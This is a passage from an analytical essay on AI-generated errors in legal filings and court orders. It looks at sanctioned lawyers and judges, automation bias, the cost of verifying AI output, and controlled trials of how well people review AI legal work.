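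The opinion stood for three weeks. On 22 July the company's lawyers wrote that it misstated the outcomes of cases and quoted words that the cited decisions did not contain. Grassley (2025) recounts that it also attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". These false attributions were serious because the lawsuit was about what the company had told investors. Neals's account of an intern doing legal research does not explain how those statements got into the opinion.

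Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and issued a corrected one in August. Grassley complained that the corrected opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals pointed to a footnote that does. He has since replaced his spoken ban on AI with a written one and strengthened the review process.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order on 20 July temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programs in public schools. Wingate (2025) explains that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents on the docket. He says the order too was an early draft that had not gone through the usual reviews. The state's lawyers pointed out errors in the order, and he replaced it on 23 July.

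The order named parties who were not in the case, referred to four people who did not appear in it, and misquoted the state law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate had at first called the mistakes "clerical". In his letter he says he meant that staff had failed to confirm some information, and that the legal reasoning was unaffected. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach Westlaw printouts of every cited case. The printouts would expose an invented case, but most of the errors the committee lists concerned the parties, the facts and the statute. Only the second clerk's review could catch those, and the clerk would have to compare the draft with the file to do so.

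Both judges blame a failure to follow procedure, and neither says whether he had read the draft before it went out. Either his own review missed errors that the parties' lawyers found, or a court order took effect without the judge having read it, which would be a more basic failure than over-reliance. *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, predicts that some judges will add the necessary checks but that those who delegate most of their work to clerks will not.

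### Orders that lawyers drafted and judges signed

In several state cases, the invented law came from a lawyer, and nobody has suggested that the judge or her staff used AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) points out that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft orders for them to sign.

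In Georgia, Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen her divorce because her husband had notified her only by publishing a notice. The court refused, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had already cited both in a filing and had apparently drafted the order. Shahid pointed out on appeal that the cases did not exist. Lynch's reply did not address this, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay her husband's legal fees.

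In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Judge Watkins, 2025), the appeal court fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could, and ordered a new hearing. The court did not determine who or what had put the cases into the order, and could only speculate that Lynch had used AI. It vacated the order refusing to reopen the divorce, though the ABA Journal incorrectly reports that it overturned the divorce decree.

A Georgia murder case followed in 2026. Hannah Payne, who is serving life in prison plus 13 years, had asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the prosecutor, used AI to draft the order she proposed to the judge and her briefs opposing the request. According to Law&Crime, her 37-page proposal became a 33-page order, so somebody had edited it. But nine citations in the final version were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction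 prosecutor* reports that Leslie later found 12 more errors. The Georgia Supreme Court vacated the order and suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months.

A month later, a Georgia appeal court found another order of this kind, in an employment case against a school district. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's list of errors. The order cited at least one invented case. It also misquoted real cases, ignored binding Georgia precedent and applied federal law on motions to dismiss, errors that a search for invented cases would not have caught.

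In California, Joan Pablo Torres Campos lost a dispute with his former partner over visits to their dog. Her lawyer had cited a nonexistent case called *Twigg*, which came from a Reddit thread. Torres's lawyer then drafted the order against him and copied in *Twigg* without looking it up, and the judge signed it. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* describes how each person accepted the citation because the previous person had.

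The California appeal court held that a judge who relies in material part on invented cases abuses her discretion. It still refused to reverse the ruling, because Torres had not objected in time and his own lawyer had submitted the order. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* concludes that lawyers need to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. Torres might have lost anyway, since the trial judge had also found that he had no substantial relationship with the dog.

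### Which failures are automation bias?

Few of these people examined the machine's answer before relying on it. In a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides filed invented citations. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) reports that one lawyer had used AI for research and another for drafting, and that neither verified the result. A court order rarely contains enough detail to show whether someone skipped the check out of complacency, because the tool usually works, or out of haste, because a deadline was close.

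Ignorance explains some early cases. Schwartz told the court in *Mata* that he had not realised ChatGPT could make up cases, which was at least possible in early 2023. The same explanation became less plausible from other lawyers with each publicised sanction. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. of Louisiana wrote in May 2026 that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse".

The lawyer Edwards was fining is the clearest example of automation bias. He had written his brief with Claude, another chatbot, and a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Edwards found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. The lawyer had direct evidence that the tool was unreliable at this task and still trusted its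 next answer. The lawyers in *Mata* may also have trusted their chatbot when they offered ChatGPT's copies as proof, although Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, which is a different fault from automation bias.

Some people edited the text but checked only its form. The edits to Payne's order removed four pages and left the bad citations. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support. The court called this a coverup. Even if the lawyers had meant well, deleting an invented citation doesn't make the statement correct.

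Many of the others trusted another person. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* trusted his client, and two of the Mississippi lawyers signed filings without reading them because colleagues had prepared them. Bill Ghiorso, an Oregon lawyer, was ill and had run out of extensions when he left a brief to his staff. It contained at least 15 invented citations, and he paid a $10,000 fine, according to Law&Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI*.

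The state judges who signed lawyers' proposed orders also belong in this group. As far as they knew, a lawyer had written the text, so they can hardly have trusted it more because it came from a machine. Warning them about automation bias would not have helped much. They needed to treat any citation they had not read as unchecked, whoever supplied it.

Whatever the psychological reason, most of the lawyers over-relied on their tools in the sense that they accepted an error they would not have made alone. Very few lawyers would invent a case themselves, although lawyers have always misread real ones.

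### What lawyers have to check

American lawyers already had duties that cover these failures. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing's claims. Professional conduct rules require competence, and the duty of candour forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. A lawyer who cites an invented case in good faith may not breach that duty when she files, but she does if she later learns the case is invented and does not tell the court.

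The American Bar Association applied these duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state regulates its own lawyers. It says that lawyers should understand the limits of the tools they use and review the output, and that managers are responsible for setting clear policies. It does not set a single standard for checking, because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. That is sensible, but it gives little help to a lawyer deciding whether to read every case cited in a brief.

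Courts have been more definite about citations. The California court in the dog dispute said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified". In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeal court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief that she had drafted largely with AI and not verified. It said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been forthcoming about it.

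### The cost of checking

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the faster an AI tool produces text, the more text a lawyer has to check by hand, so the net benefit is often negligible. He calls this the verification-value paradox.

Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to research and write a brief with 20 citations, and a model drafts it in one. Checking that the cases exist takes two minutes each, or 40 minutes in all. Reading them closely enough to know what they hold takes 20 minutes each, or 6 hours 40 minutes in all.

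| How the lawyer checks the draft | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| Looks up each case | 1 hour 40 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Reads each case | 7 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |

On these invented figures, most of the time saved comes from not reading the cases. The tool is still worth using if she reads them, but it saves much less time than its speed suggests. She is also strongly tempted to look the cases up without reading them, especially if she charges a fixed fee. If she bills by the hour, Formal Opinion 512 allows her to charge for the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.

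Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who uses AI to prepare for hearings, thinks it saves time even when its work is carefully checked. After issuing a 130-page ruling he had written in the usual way, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact for the same case. He estimates in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that the parties could have had a checked ruling in two months instead of ten. But this was one case, and he already knew it thoroughly when he looked at the draft. A judge who started with the draft might check more slowly or miss more.

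Software can do part of the checking. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, has her clerks use AI to look for invented cases in her orders before she issues them. Neals and Wingate also had citation-checking software, but nobody ran their drafts through it.

When a lawyer doesn't check citations, other people have to. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a brief in Texas that cited only one real case, which the opposing lawyer had supplied. Someone at the court or on the other side had to establish that the other cases did not exist.

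### Error rates of legal research tools

How much checking is worthwhile also depends on how often the tools are wrong. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested research products from the companies behind Westlaw and Lexis. These products retrieve real documents before answering, but between 17% and 33% of the answers contained what the researchers called a hallucination. The researchers included answers that misstated the law or cited a source that did not support them, so the figures cover far more than invented cases.

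Those products have changed a great deal since then, so the figures should be treated as historical. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests language models, reported that ChatGPT and three specialist legal research products each answered roughly 80% of about 200 research questions accurately, compared with 71% for lawyers working without AI. The comparison did not include Westlaw or Lexis. If the result holds for ordinary legal work, a lawyer who refuses to use such a tool may make more mistakes than one who uses it, although her mistakes are less likely to include a nonexistent case.

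Charlotin's database can't be used to calculate error rates for particular tools. Of the 117 American entries that involve lawyers and name a tool, about half list ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers. The lower count for specialist products may mean that they are safer or just that fewer people use them. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeal court, dealt with a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal company provides the tool.

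### Errors that nobody can look up

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the 361 American lawyer entries for 2026 could represent one AI-assisted filing in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The rise in cases does not prove that lawyers are becoming careless, because more of them use AI and more judges and opponents look for its mistakes. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, since people would then have found more cases from earlier years too. But few people have reason to check the citations in an old brief.

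The list is also weighted towards errors that are easy to prove. In April 2026 a federal court in New York fined the lawyer Tricia Lindsay $2,500 for invented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) shows that the judge counted only cases that could not be found, or that were not at the citation she gave and had nothing to do with her point. He left out cases on the right topic whose holdings she had completely mischaracterised, although he called those citations "grossly misleading". He could establish the invented ones quickly, and they were enough to fine her.

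| Error in the generated text | What someone must do to find it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Search for its name or citation |
| An invented quotation from a real case | Search the text of the case |
| A real case cited for something it does not hold | Read the case |
| A missing case that supports the other side | Repeat the research |
| A summary that leaves out an important fact | Read the documents that the model summarised |

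The online workers in Beck and colleagues' study also caught simple slips much more often than errors of understanding. If lawyers and judges are at all like them, they most often miss the errors at the bottom of the table, and those errors almost never appear in Charlotin's list.

Suppose a model summarises 300 pages of evidence in an eviction case. The summary includes the fact that the tenant stopped paying rent in March but omits a February letter in which she asked the landlord to repair the heating. Every sentence in the summary is true, and checking citations would not reveal the omission because there are none.

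It is also hard to tell whether an error changed the result. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes that Neals's corrected opinion reached the same conclusion as the withdrawn one. The case may have been so clear that the invented material made no difference. But Neals had already ruled publicly, and judges can be as reluctant as anyone else to change their minds.

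The Volokh Conspiracy's post on the two federal judges advises litigants to check every adverse ruling for invented cases, which is cheaper than an appeal. The tenant could check the judge's citations but not the summary of her evidence, because the judge would normally have no duty to show it to her.

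## What controlled trials show about checking AI work

If a summary leaves out the tenant's letter about her heating, nobody involved in the real case may ever notice. In an experiment, the researchers know about the letter and can count how many readers missed it. Courts have told lawyers to review AI output carefully, mostly without knowing how well people do this. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that nobody can judge how far to rely on a legal tool without evidence of how often it fails, how badly, and how easily a user could tell. Only a few trials of legal work come close to supplying that evidence, and law students were the participants in most of them. (Trials of risk scores with real judges measured how decisions changed, but not how often a wrong score misled anyone.)

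### Debt cases in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues ran the most informative trial, on default judgments in debt cases, which court staff in Los Angeles check in about four minutes each. Their assistant uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The creditor's file averages about 55 pages, and for each legal requirement the assistant finds the relevant pages and picks out quotations. Software discards any quotation that does not appear in the file. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation linked to the passages it relied on.

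Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 real cases and decide whether the creditor had met seven requirements. For example, the creditor had to sue within four years of the last payment and could not ask for more in the default judgment than in its original complaint.

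With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and the time spent on each requirement fell by 25.9%. The published results for each requirement are detailed enough to reconstruct which mistakes the students made in the 204 case reviews analysed for each group:

| | Defects missed | Valid items rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 22 of 89 | 145 of 1,339 | 167 |
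| With the assistant | 14 of 89 | 77 of 1,339 | 91 |

Almost nine-tenths of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer items that were in order, which mainly helps creditors. The court, however, rejects too few requests. In a random sample of 92, it rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. It therefore has few wrongful rejections to avoid, so the eight extra defects that students caught matter more to it. In six of those eight, creditors asked for more than they had originally claimed. The assistant might help court staff more than it helped the students, who were already quick to reject cases and so had less room to improve.

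Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by looking for cases where the assistant's recommendation was wrong, assisted students accepted it, and unassisted students got the answer right. They found some over-reliance across the requirements, but it affected few cases, and students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Because the measure compares different students, some of the apparent over-reliance may just be one student being less careful than another.

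Based on its accuracy figures, the assistant would have made about 106 errors alone. Students using it made 91, which was fewer than students without it made, though their lead over the assistant could be due to chance. If they caught most of the assistant's errors, they accepted at most 52, so at least 39 of their own errors must have come from under-reliance, meaning that they rejected correct recommendations.

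Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the people who prepared the answer key agreed about the last payment only 88% of the time. The students were new to the work, had a checklist that the court does not normally use, and used the assistant for only a few hours. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court that should show whether staff become careless once they are used to the assistant.

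### Judges with a chatbot in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran a much larger trial with working judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, and its footnotes link to the passages it found. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, to three groups: 1,197 got JudgeGPT and a course on using it, 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

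The main result, that courts resolved 6.3% more cases, comes from comparing districts by the share of judges that Mehmood and colleagues had assigned to the JudgeGPT course in March 2024. It does not come from comparing the three groups, because the court records cover whole districts and end in December 2024, before the general course began. A district with the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no trained judges.

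That is a surprisingly large effect. If only the trained judges sped up, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases, or about 36 extra a month on an average caseload. Yet judges who took the JudgeGPT course sent it only roughly 22 prompts a month in their first 40 weeks. One good answer may have helped with several cases, or trained judges may have passed what they learned on to colleagues. But the estimate rests on a single year of results, and the records were not available when Mehmood and colleagues registered their plan for the trial.

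When the share of trained judges rose by a typical amount, appeals fell by less than 1% of their average rate. This fall is not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. Even a clear fall would be weak evidence about undetected errors, because people appeal only when they are unhappy with a result, think they have grounds and can afford to continue.

Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Ten of the people it wronged notice and appeal, and ten other people appeal correct judgments, for a total of 20 appeals. The judges then start to rely on summaries that omit evidence, and they get 30 more cases wrong without the losing parties noticing. Errors have risen by 60%, but there are still 20 appeals. If the judgments have also become better written, some people may decide not to appeal, which would lower the appeal rate.

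The Pakistani figures count appeals to other judges within the trial courts. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence, but they may take years to appear.

Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges trained on JudgeGPT, against 42% for judges without access. The model's ratings matched those of two Pakistani lawyers nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other, so it probably measures fairly well how good an opinion looks to a lawyer. But the judges supplied the opinions themselves, and comparing two texts does not reveal evidence that the judge left out.

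In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to explain law or procedure. In about a fifth, they asked for something closer to judging, such as an assessment of the right decision or reasons written with little input from the judge. Over-reliance would matter most for these prompts, but the trial did not measure how often the answers were wrong or whether the judges noticed. Researchers could still measure both by checking a sample of answers in the chat logs and comparing the wrong ones with the judgments that followed.

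### Wrong advice before and after a verdict

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 Spanish adults, few of whom had a legal background, to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The researchers designed a fictitious AI system to agree with the witnesses in the first two cases and wrongly contradict them in the third. Some participants saw the system's rating before making their own judgment, and the others saw it afterwards.

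In the third case, 66.2% of the participants who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. But those who judged first then saw the rating too and had to confirm or change it, and only 43.2% of them gave the right answer. This was not significantly better than the other group, where 34.2% were right at the same step.

Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the wrong advice and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a correct judgment. Only ten of the 74 accepted the system's answer, so several must have changed theirs to "medium" instead. That change would still leave an innocent defendant worse off.

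Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people and nine cases, three of which came with a wrong rating. This time participants estimated the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average of 18, and people who had already seen the wrong rating gave 28. Once everyone had seen the wrong ratings, the advantage of judging first disappeared again. Of those who judged first, 31.3% were right in all three cases, compared with 29.5% of the others.

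The participants were volunteers judging fictional defendants, and officials may behave differently. Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a risk score for prisoners in Catalonia. They cite a report that officials there disagree with the score only 3.2% of the time. This low rate could mean that officials defer more than volunteers do, or that most prisoners are easy to classify.

### Summaries and highlighting

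The form of the advice can matter as well as its timing. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, had 206 American law students answer questions about three complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. The students worked with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither. Highlighting alone cut the average time by roughly 30%, from about 22 minutes to under 16. Summaries alone saved no significant time, and students given both were slower than those given only highlighting. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

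The highlighting marked the words that had most influenced the model's summary, so it kept students reading the document and may have helped them navigate it. A one-sentence summary could hardly answer detailed questions about a complaint. The data also date from early 2022, so the result is weak evidence about the long summaries judges can now get from language models.

Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both rated good enough to publish, which was 58 out of 100. The trial shows that good AI assistance can save time without lowering accuracy. It did not test whether students catch mistakes, because a student could have trusted every summary completely without harm.

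### Deciding before seeing the advice

One common proposal is to make reviewers commit to an answer before the software shows its own. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, helped by an AI that was sometimes wrong. Measures that made people think for themselves, including having to answer first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. These measures most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made their own estimate first and revised it after seeing a risk score.

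Their own results are less encouraging, because wrong advice still worsened judgments people had already made. So a court would do better to record the first judgment than to rely on the reviewer to stand by it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, software should give a second opinion, and another person or a committee should examine any disagreement. In the invented court office with 1,000 files, someone would have to re-examine the 160 on which the reviewer and the tool disagreed, but nobody would re-examine the 20 that both got wrong.

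The main drawback of requiring reviewers to form their own judgment first is time, since they have to do the whole job before the software can help. People also resent the effort. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants who had to write their own response first found it too much work, and relied more on the AI when they no longer had to write one. A court that imposed this requirement only in serious cases might therefore make its staff less careful with the rest.

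That paper recommends requiring the extra step only when the AI is not highly confident. This would work badly if a model is just as confident when it is wrong, as *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports from its tests of legal verdicts. It seems safer to choose files for the extra step according to what is at stake, or at random.

Committing to an answer first could also make people reject good advice in order to defend that answer, but there is little evidence on this. In Agudo and colleagues' smaller experiment, 35.1% of people who judged first were right in both cases where the AI was right, compared with 63.2% of people who had already seen its advice. But the 35.1% figure is based on answers given before people saw the advice, so it doesn't show whether they later rejected it. The larger experiment found no significant difference.

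Using AI from the start may not weaken people's own reasoning as much as feared. In a trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start or only as a final editor, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that those who used it early did better later, even without it. This is encouraging for learning, but a student can write a better analysis and still miss an invented quotation.

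### Citations to the record

Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which a tool's explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong recommendations. A fluent explanation gives the reader a reason to agree without helping her find out whether it is true, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. A link to the sentence in the file that supposedly supports the answer is more useful, because she can read that sentence herself.

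The Los Angeles assistant supplied citations and short explanations with its recommendations, and the students using it did well. But they all had the citations, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations. A third group with the same recommendations but no citations would have shown how much the citations help.

Connecting a model to real sources seems to limit how much it makes up. Schwarcz and colleagues had law students do six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which draws on legal sources, with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, or without AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). Newer models may do better than o1-preview.

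A citation cannot point to something the tool missed. Students in Los Angeles found only three of six defects in a debt's ownership record, with or without the assistant. A reader who goes straight to the highlighted line may also miss a contradiction on the next page. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes software that points out omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of sworn pretrial testimony. This would help with the omitted letter if the software found it, but a reader who sees an empty list of omissions may conclude that there are none.

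Citations may also lead people to reject correct advice when the evidence is scattered. If the proof that a creditor owns a debt is spread across four contracts, no single quotation will look convincing.

### Questions that are quicker to check than to answer

The assistant in Los Angeles helped much more with some requirements than with others:

| What the student had to do | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
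|---|---|---|
| Find the balance that the original lender wrote off | 62% | 30% |
| Find the last payment date and check the four-year limit | 47% | 34% |
| Trace the debt from one owner to the next | 44% (could be chance) | 18% (could be chance) |
| Compare the sums in the complaint and the request | 5% (could be chance) | 24% |

Checking a date on a highlighted page takes seconds, much less time than finding it in 55 pages. Tracing ownership requires more reasoning, and a student checking the answer has to repeat much of it. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where people can check an answer faster than they can produce one.

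The same principle explains why JudgeGPT's designers encouraged judges to use it for improving text. A judge who asks for a clearer version of her own paragraph already knows what it should say. If she asks an open question about an unfamiliar area of law, she may need an hour of research to check the answer.

A court that followed this principle strictly would give up some of the most valuable uses of AI, since people most want help with questions they cannot easily answer. Even a simple search is quick to check only when it finds something. If the assistant reports that a file contains no proof of the last payment, the reviewer has to read the whole file to confirm it. A hurried reviewer might accept this answer without checking and reject a valid claim.

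### Training

Training reduced only commission errors in Skitka's flight simulator. The JudgeGPT course had six 90-minute evening lectures, with drafting and research exercises and repeated warnings to check sources. Judges who took this course used a larger share of their prompts for improving text and summarising, and a smaller share for open legal questions, than judges who had JudgeGPT but took the general course.

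The course on using JudgeGPT also led judges to use it far more. They sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges who had access but only general training. Although they had learned to avoid open questions, they still asked more of them in total unless the share of such questions fell by nearly nine-tenths. Mehmood and colleagues treat heavier use as a success, and it may be one if most of the answers are right. But training that makes judges more careful with each answer can still expose litigants to more mistakes if it also leads judges to ask for many more answers.

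The trial did not test whether trained judges were better at spotting errors, or whether the warnings led them to reject correct answers. A short test could measure both by mixing real but unfamiliar cases with invented ones, since a judge who rejected everything unfamiliar would catch every invented case but also reject useful real ones. The judges in the Pakistan trial were volunteers competing for a trip to a symposium in Zurich, so other courts may struggle to get the same effort from their judges.

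### Time for each file

On average, the students in Los Angeles did not need the full ten minutes per case. The published times imply that they spent about 5.8 minutes on the seven requirements without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it, which is close to the court's normal pace of four minutes. These figures exclude any time they spent on the file in general.

That is encouraging, but the reviewers could slow down for difficult files, which staff with a long queue may not be able to do. Worledge and colleagues think a shorter time limit could increase the assistant's accuracy advantage, because unaided reviewers would not finish their checks. It could also increase over-reliance, since opening the cited pages is easy to skip. They did not test either possibility, but a trial could by randomly assigning reviewers either four or ten minutes.

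The court's staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, so each extra minute per request adds as much as 500 hours of work. Extra time also doesn't guarantee better decisions. The unaided students had plenty of time and still rejected 145 items that were in order, although inexperience may explain much of that.

### Planted errors

A court could test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by occasionally giving them wrong output on purpose. Airports test screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images they check. Agudo and colleagues planted wrong advice to study how people respond to it, but none of these trials tested planted errors as a routine check on people doing their normal jobs.

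Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when a tool rarely fails. If a court whose tool gets ten of 1,000 files wrong adds 20 files with planted mistakes, one in 34 files will contain an error instead of one in 100. Weak evidence suggests that encountering errors makes people check more. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found that those who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for those who never had. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, which may explain the difference.

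If the reviewer catches 16 of the 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The court would need more planted files, or results from several reviewers, to say much about how safe its process is. Pooled results would be closer to the evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human review.

The planted mistakes would also have to resemble the ones the tool actually makes. A court that tested only for invented case names would score well but learn little about the errors it is most likely to miss.

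Checking 20 planted files at six minutes each would take the reviewer two hours, and someone would have to prepare them. The court should use copies of closed cases so that a planted mistake can't end up in a real judgment. It should also count how often reviewers reject correct output, because people who expect planted mistakes may start to see mistakes that aren't there.

Testing judges is more delicate than testing staff because whoever controls the test could use poor scores to pressure a judge. A court could give each judge her results privately and publish only the average. The court would then know how well its judges check AI work overall, but litigants would not know whether their own judge had missed most of the errors.

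## Whether responsibility can stay with a person who only approves

A judge who missed most of the planted errors would still have signed every ruling. *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* (Browning, 2025) states the usual view that ultimate responsibility always stays with the "flesh-and-blood judge". Supporters of assisted judging can mostly accept this, because a named person takes responsibility for the ruling and litigants can appeal against it. People who think a human must always decide say this isn't enough, because a judge who never weighed a case can't sincerely answer for the result. Critics of human review suspect that the judge's signature serves mainly to identify someone to blame.

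They disagree partly because "responsible" is ambiguous. A judge can be responsible for a ruling in the sense that she is liable for it, as a dog's owner may be liable for a bite, or in the sense that she made the decision. Signing a ruling is usually enough to make her liable, but it can't make her responsible in the second sense if she didn't make the decision.

### Authority, knowledge and control

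Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that a person is responsible for an act only if she knew what she was doing and had control over it. An official decision also requires authority. The judge in the tenancy dispute asked a language model for a draft, made two small edits and signed. She clearly had authority, while the model and its supplier had none, so nothing bound the tenant until the judge signed.

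It is harder to say whether the judge knows enough to be responsible for the ruling. If she has read the draft, she knows what it orders and the reasons it gives. But if the draft ignores a letter in the file, she can't know whether the ruling is right unless she has read the letter. She also needs some idea of the mistakes the model tends to make, and perhaps nobody has told her.

Control means a real ability to decide otherwise. The law allows the judge to reject the draft, but she also needs time to work out what should replace it. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that panellists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings. In a three-hour morning, that is less than two minutes a case. A judge could refuse to sign in that time, but she could hardly reach a different decision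 and write it up.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible even when they could not have done otherwise. This seems right for a judge who reads the whole file and agrees with the draft ruling. She is responsible for the ruling even if her backlog would have made her sign it anyway, because her own assessment of the case led her to sign.

A judge who signs a model's ruling on a tenant's case without reading it may still be to blame. We blame a drunk driver for a crash even if he couldn't stop in time, because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, the judge chose to sign a ruling she hadn't checked. If court managers set a quota that left her two minutes a case, they share the blame. But blaming her for carelessness doesn't make the model's reasoning her own, so even if several people are to blame, a judge still hasn't decided the tenant's case.

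### Drafts by law clerks

Judges have long signed opinions that other people drafted. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, explains in ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* that busy trial judges cannot write a first draft on every issue, so most ask their law clerks to do it. If signing a clerk's draft counts as deciding, a defender of AI drafting can ask why signing a model's draft should not count too.

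American law attributes a text to the person who adopts it. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised judges who copy the winning lawyer's proposed findings word for word, but held that the findings are still the court's. The Oregon judges who fined Bill Ghiorso took a similar view of lawyers. Law&Crime quotes them as saying that the lawyer who signs a brief certifies its citations, whether a colleague or a computer wrote the first draft.

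But Scheindlin discussed each issue with the clerk before he began drafting, so he knew how she wanted to rule. She then reviewed his draft very carefully and often edited it extensively. Her practice is a good precedent for Xavier Rodriguez, who has a tool draft some rulings after he has decided, but a poor one for a judge who learns the outcome from the draft.

Clerks sometimes suggest the outcome. Most US Supreme Court justices share memos in which a single clerk summarises a petition and recommends whether the court should hear the case. In *Injustice on Appeal* (2013), William Richman and William Reynolds criticised federal appeal courts for leaving too much of the work on routine appeals to staff. If they are right, the comparison with clerks may only show that judges already approve too much work done by others.

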